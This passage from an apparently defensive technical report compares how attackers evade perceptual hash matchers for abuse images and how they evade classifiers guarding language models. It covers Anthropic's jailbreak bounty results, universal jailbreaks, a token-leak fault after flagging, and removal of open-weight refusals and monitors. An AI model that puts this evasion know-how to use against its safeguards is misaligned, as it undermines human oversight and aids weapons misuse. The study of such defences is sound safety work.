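The radius and the size of the attacks are both measured as the straight-line distance between two pictures across all their colour values. A 512 by 512 picture has 786,432 of these values, so dividing the distance by the square root of that number, about 887, gives the root-mean-square pixel change used for the earlier attacks.

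| Change to the upload | Distance | Root-mean-square pixel change | Steps out of 255 | White-box success against DualShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.09 | None, with 99.9% confidence |
| Smallest attack | 40 | 0.045 | 11.5 | 0.09% |
| Middle attack | 90 | 0.10 | 26 | 4.6% |
| Largest attack | 180 | 0.20 | 52 | 30.8% |

The smallest attack changes the picture by more than 130 times the certified radius, and the largest by about 600 times. Changing fewer than 1 per cent of the colour values by a single step would be enough to reach the radius. Even rounding colour values to whole steps, as happens when someone resizes and saves a picture, typically changes the picture by about 1.0, more than three times the radius.

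The evidence for protection against realistic attacks therefore comes from the experiments, which had limits. The black-box attacker received the distance between hashes but could make only 1,500 queries per image, while Jain and colleagues allowed up to 8 million. The white-box attacker knew about the defence but apparently didn't average over its random noise when searching for an effective change to the image. Averaging is a standard way to attack a randomised system, so an attack that used it might succeed more often.

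DualShield seems to force attackers to damage images more. The smallest attack always worked against unprotected NeuralHash but never worked with DualShield. To succeed in 60 per cent of cases with DualShield, the attacker needed the largest attack, which leaves an image with a structural similarity of only about 0.2 to the original.

### Images already in circulation

The part of DualShield that alters images before publication can't protect known abuse images. Offenders publish those images and have no reason to make them easier to detect. By the time an investigator adds an image to a hash list, unaltered copies are already circulating, and nobody can replace them. Photographers and news agencies could use the method on new images, though the alteration is often visible. The altered images' structural similarity to the originals ranged from about 0.6 to 0.99, depending on the hash function.

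Without the prior alteration, DualShield is much weaker. The table shows average success rates over the three attack sizes.

| Attack | No defence | Noisy comparisons only | Full DualShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, average of eight hashes | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% |
| Black-box, average of eight hashes | 20.6% | 18.0% | 1.3% |
| White-box, NeuralHash | 100% | 71.3% | 20.6% |
| Black-box, NeuralHash | 35.2% | 31.9% | 4.4% |

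Noisy comparisons alone barely affect black-box attacks. The two CertPHash versions, one of which matches everything, lower the average success rate of white-box attacks. Such attacks on the other six hashes still succeed 58 per cent of the time.

The noise also makes ordinary copies harder to recognise. For one common geometric edit at its mildest setting, NeuralHash missed no copies without the noise and about a quarter with it. These misses could easily outweigh the benefit. Suppose 30 of every 100 uploads of known images had such an edit and 5 came from white-box attackers. At the measured rates, adding noise would miss about 7 of the edited copies and catch fewer than 2 of the attacks.

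Another difficulty is that the platform adds noise to the reference image, and it usually doesn't have a copy of that image if it is illegal. The mathematics would also work if the platform added noise only to the upload and compared the result with a stored hash, but the experiments don't cover that version.

Every comparison also requires extra computation. A vote over 100 pairs requires 200 hash computations, and a full certificate requires 10,200. A platform couldn't do that for every upload against every entry on a long list, though it could first use the ordinary hash to pick out likely matches. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* warns that fingerprinting faces "significant scaling costs" even without this repetition.

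### Why replacing a hash function is slow

Adopting CertPHash or the method of Jiang and colleagues would require hashing the original images again. The old hashes can't be converted because they lack most of the images' detail.

At a hundredth of a second per image, one processor could rehash the images behind NCMEC's 12.1 million shared hashes in about 34 hours, but reaching the originals is harder. Few organisations are legally allowed to hold abuse images, and a shared list can include entries from several of them, perhaps in different countries. Each would have to find its files, run the same version of the new function and share the results. A victim who had submitted only a hash of their own picture would have to submit a new hash.

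The organisations that use the list also have to agree on the change. A company that switched early could not use new entries that others had hashed only with the old function. Companies could avoid this by running both functions for several years and accepting a match from either, but that would take more computing and produce the false matches of both.

CertPHash might seem to offer a shortcut because it imitates an existing hash. If the imitation were close enough, a platform could compare its output with the old list. But the published guarantee covers only the distance between two CertPHash hashes. Let $h$ be the old hash of a listed picture $x$. By the triangle inequality,

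$$D(f(x+\delta),h)\le D(f(x+\delta),f(x))+D(f(x),h).$$

CertPHash limits the first term on the right. The second term is the imitation's error on that picture, and their sum must stay within the matching threshold. Only someone with the original picture can measure that error, so extending the guarantee to the old list would again require access to the images.

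## Attack cost against fixed matchers and learned classifiers

Operators rarely replace a hash function, so an attack that works once can keep working for years. The attacker can then use it on many images, which reduces the development effort per image.

### A cost model

Suppose an attacker wants to get $k$ items past a detector. Obtaining access and finding a method costs $F$, which the attacker pays once. Altering each item costs $m$, and checking that the alteration worked costs $v$. The total cost is

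$$C=F+k(m+v).$$

This is the earlier model for NeuralHash, with the effort per image split into altering and checking.

In a hypothetical example, $F$ is 40 hours and $m+v$ is 1 minute. A single item takes just over 40 hours, but 1,000 items take about 57 hours in total, or 3.4 minutes each. If detector updates force the attacker to spend $F$ again for every 100 items, 1,000 items take about 417 hours, or 25 minutes each.

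An attacker would rarely have to start from nothing after an update. If adapting the old method took 10 hours instead of 40, the attacker would spend about 9 minutes per item. At 1 minute per item, the attacker gets through 100 items in less than two hours, so the operator would have to notice the attack and respond the same day. With monthly updates, an automated attack could process about 40,000 items between updates, and $F$ would add less than 4 seconds to each.

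Attackers can also share $F$, as they did after Ygvar published how to extract NeuralHash. Having a copy of the function also keeps $v$ low, because its owner can test altered pictures in private.

### Does training make a detector harder to attack?

A detector trained on examples can be easy to attack, although PhotoDNA's history might suggest that only deterministic, hand-written rules are. NeuralHash is both learned and deterministic, and attackers broke it within hours of Ygvar's release. Training even helped them by giving them exact gradients.

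The best evidence comes from tests that keep the function the same and change only the attacker's access. In *Double Down on Defense*, attacks on eight unprotected learned hashes almost always succeeded when the attacker had the model, but only about a fifth of the time when the attacker could make only a limited number of queries. PhotoDNA, which is hand-designed, shows a similar pattern over time. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* notes that attacks on it followed soon after the leak.

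For attackers who can only query the hash function, NeuralHash, which is learned, is not clearly harder or easier to attack than hand-designed hashes. Madden and colleagues found it harder to evade than PhotoDNA but easier than PDQ. In 2026, Krylov and colleagues compared forged matches on four hashes and found that attacks on NeuralHash succeeded most often, but the forged images were among the worst in quality. Bhatia and Meng also exploited NeuralHash's approximate linearity using only queries.

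NeuralHash is still a matcher, so these results don't settle how hard it is to attack a learned classifier. Abelson and colleagues review research on that question. Two teams showed in 2013 that small changes to an input can fool a trained classifier, and later work broke most of the proposed defences or found that they made the classifier less accurate. According to the review, an attacker who has the model, or even just its training data, can alter almost any content to escape detection. Abelson and colleagues conclude that matchers and classifiers have very similar security properties, at least against a knowledgeable attacker.

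### Effort figures for classifiers that guard AI models

Some AI companies use learned classifiers to stop language models from helping people with, for example, chemical weapons. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject. In the cost model, a universal jailbreak has a high $F$ but a low $m$, because someone who has found one can reuse it on many questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable help with most of them.

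The AI company Anthropic developed a safeguard for its Claude models. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. A language model generates examples of both, and the developers train two classifiers on the examples. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through.

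To test a prototype, the developers invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. Of these, 183 actively took part, according to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months, and the paper's mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests for practical use, so this result applies to a stricter system than the company could have offered to customers.

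A public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons followed in February 2025. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. No one passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. The four shared $55,000.

The demonstration doesn't necessarily show that the second system was weaker than the prototype. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, there is still a 28 per cent chance that they will find none in 4,720 hours.

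Anthropic gives two reasons why the demonstration was easier than a real attack, corresponding to $v$ and $F$. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real offender would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and update the classifiers after finding a weakness.

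*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of the system, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The oldest version evaluates prompts and answers separately. The "exchange classifier" evaluates each answer together with its prompt. In the two-stage version, a classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The production version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activations. In the table, an attack is high-risk if it got answers to at least six of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

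| Version | Queries | High-risk attacks | Queries per high-risk attack | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 | 27 hours on average for those four |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 | 100 hours for that one |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the five |
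| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 30 hours for that one |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version. It has the lowest rate of high-risk attacks in the table, but one such attack is very little evidence. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The three newer versions together give stronger evidence of improvement, with 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest version's rate. Part of that difference may come from changes to the contest, since the organisers replaced four of the eight questions and cut the rewards for less universal attacks in the last two rounds.

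Contest results can also make a system look safer than it is. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Expert times come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to succeed with the earlier system and more than 7 hours with the later one, roughly 40 times as long. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Results varied widely between companies and subjects, and more capable models were not much harder to attack. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort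 a company puts into its safeguards.

The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so someone else had already done most of the work counted in $F$. For the second system, the expert had to develop a new method. Spread over 100 questions, 7 hours adds about 4 minutes to each.

The institute's 7 hours is the time one specialist needed to succeed, while the demonstration's 3,700 hours is the total for everyone who took part, including beginners, people who gave up and people who tried the same ideas as others. The specialist's time is closer to $F$ for a skilled attacker, and the group's total better reflects how rarely people succeed. The demonstration's prizes also came to only about $15 per hour of collective effort, which may not have attracted the best attackers.

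### Four properties compared

The table compares the three hash functions and the AI classifiers on the properties introduced at the start.

| Detector | Made by | Same input, same result | How often it changes | Who can test privately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Hand | Yes | Rarely | Licensees, and anyone with the leaked library |
| PDQ | Hand | Yes | Rarely | Anyone |
| NeuralHash | Training | Yes, apart from rounding differences between devices | Rarely | Anyone who extracts it from an Apple device |
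| Constitutional classifiers | Training | Not always, since the guarded model's answers can vary | Several versions within about a year | Only the company |

The AI classifiers differ from NeuralHash in three properties, so their higher $F$ can't be attributed to any one of the three. Like NeuralHash, they are trained, and training is the only property the simple claim relies on.

Attackers' access to the system probably explains much of the difference. A similar difference appears between closed AI models and open-weight ones, whose developers publish the numbers that define them. The UK AI Security Institute reports that users with few resources can remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor, and that the developer can't repair copies already in circulation. The institute's experts broke these models much faster than well-defended closed ones. Someone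 who has downloaded the weights is in much the same position as someone with an extracted copy of NeuralHash.

A platform that changes its hash function has to replace every entry on a list it shares with other organisations. A classifier has no such list, so the company can revise the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the model without asking anyone else. Sharma and colleagues also add automatically generated attacks to the training data. Training may therefore help defenders mainly by making updates easier, so that attackers have to repeat part of the work in $F$ more often. A company that never updated its classifier would lose that advantage.

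Randomness probably contributes least. If a jailbreak works half the time, the attacker can repeat it and needs two attempts on average. Having to repeat it deters the attacker only if each failure carries a risk. The randomised matching tested on image hashes has the same limitation.

### Where the comparison fails

A new picture passes a matcher without being altered, because the matcher detects only known images. A classifier judges an open class of content, so an attacker gains nothing just by asking a new question, but the boundary of what it should block is less certain. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are fine and recipes for mustard gas are not, but many legitimate chemistry questions fall somewhere in between.

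A fixed matcher must also have a far lower false-positive rate than a learned classifier. The production version of the AI classifiers refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, some of it no doubt correctly. At that rate, a matcher would have flagged 4.8 million of the 9.6 billion items that Microsoft processed in 2024, when the company identified about 26,000 as abuse material. Refusing a harmless chemistry question is an inconvenience, but wrongly flagging someone for child abuse material could lead to a police investigation. Matching strictly enough to avoid such errors makes a matcher easier to evade.

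Changes to an image and changes to a prompt have no common unit. Image studies measure changes to pixels or estimate how different two pictures look. The nearest equivalent for a jailbreak is how much worse the model's answers become. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two attacks on Claude Opus 4. The model normally answered 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 32.3 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under the other. Neither drop can be compared in size with a pixel change of 0.10.

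Someone who alters a picture can see immediately whether it still shows what it should, but someone with little training in chemistry can't tell whether a model's instructions are correct, and testing them may be slow and dangerous. For a weapons question, $v$ may therefore be the largest part of the attack cost, yet contests with automatic graders leave out most of $v$.

Even hours are not always comparable. In 2021, Prokos and colleagues needed four hours of computing time for each attempt to forge a PhotoDNA match, but an attacker could run the attempts unattended or many at once. The contest figures are hours of human work, estimated from logs or reported by the participants.

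The risks of a failed attempt also differ. Uploading a listed abuse image that still matches can lead to a report to NCMEC. A failed jailbreak usually produces a refusal, perhaps followed by closer monitoring of the account. Contest participants were allowed to fail thousands of times. Adding these risks to $v$ would require assigning a value to the chance of arrest, which would vary enormously between attackers.

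### Combining detectors

If a system flags an item when either of two detectors flags it, an attacker has to evade both. Suppose each detector misses 10 per cent of altered items. If the failures are independent, 1 per cent of altered items get past both. If both detectors miss the same items, 10 per cent get through and the second detector adds nothing. A second detector can also increase false flags. If each detector wrongly flags 1 item in 1,000, the two together may wrongly flag almost 2.

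A second detector therefore helps more when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get harmful answers. The linear probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with one classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, although running two classifiers takes more compute. A probe needs very little compute because it reuses calculations the guarded model has already done. In one of the paper's examples, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate model.

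Tests on recorded attacks favor the probe, because the people who made those attacks weren't trying to fool it. The researchers also chose the averaging weights on the same data they used to measure success, although equal weights did almost as well. The contest on the production version was a harder test because participants could adapt to the combined system, but its single high-risk attack doesn't show how much the probe contributed.

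The production version runs its detectors in sequence to save money. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5 per cent to the classifier, and the system refuses 0.05 per cent of all exchanges. An exchange the probe doesn't flag never reaches the classifier. Apple's second hash had the same weakness. But the probe's loose threshold sends on roughly 110 exchanges for every one the system refuses, so an attacker's exchange has to look quite harmless to avoid the second check.

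One alteration can defeat both detectors if the attacker can test against both while making it, as Hao and colleagues did with five image hashes. Attackers can also exploit parts that detectors share, as Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer did in 2020 with a common resizing step. Two classifiers built on the same base model, or trained on the same examples, could miss similar content.

A system can fail even when its detectors classify correctly. In the bounty contest for Anthropic's prototype, one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software fault that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A second classifier would not have helped if the same software had been responsible for stopping the answer.

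Combining a matcher with a learned classifier is a promising way to detect abuse images because each may catch what the other misses. An alteration designed to change an image's hash often leaves its subject obvious, so the classifier may still recognise it. The classifier might also catch new material, which the matcher misses. The hash studies tested attacks only on matchers, so how much more work it would take to evade both detectors is unknown. If both ran on the user's device, an attacker could extract them and test changes to an image against both. If the classifier ran on a server instead, the attacker could test privately only against the matcher. Testing against the classifier would mean uploading the image and risking a report.
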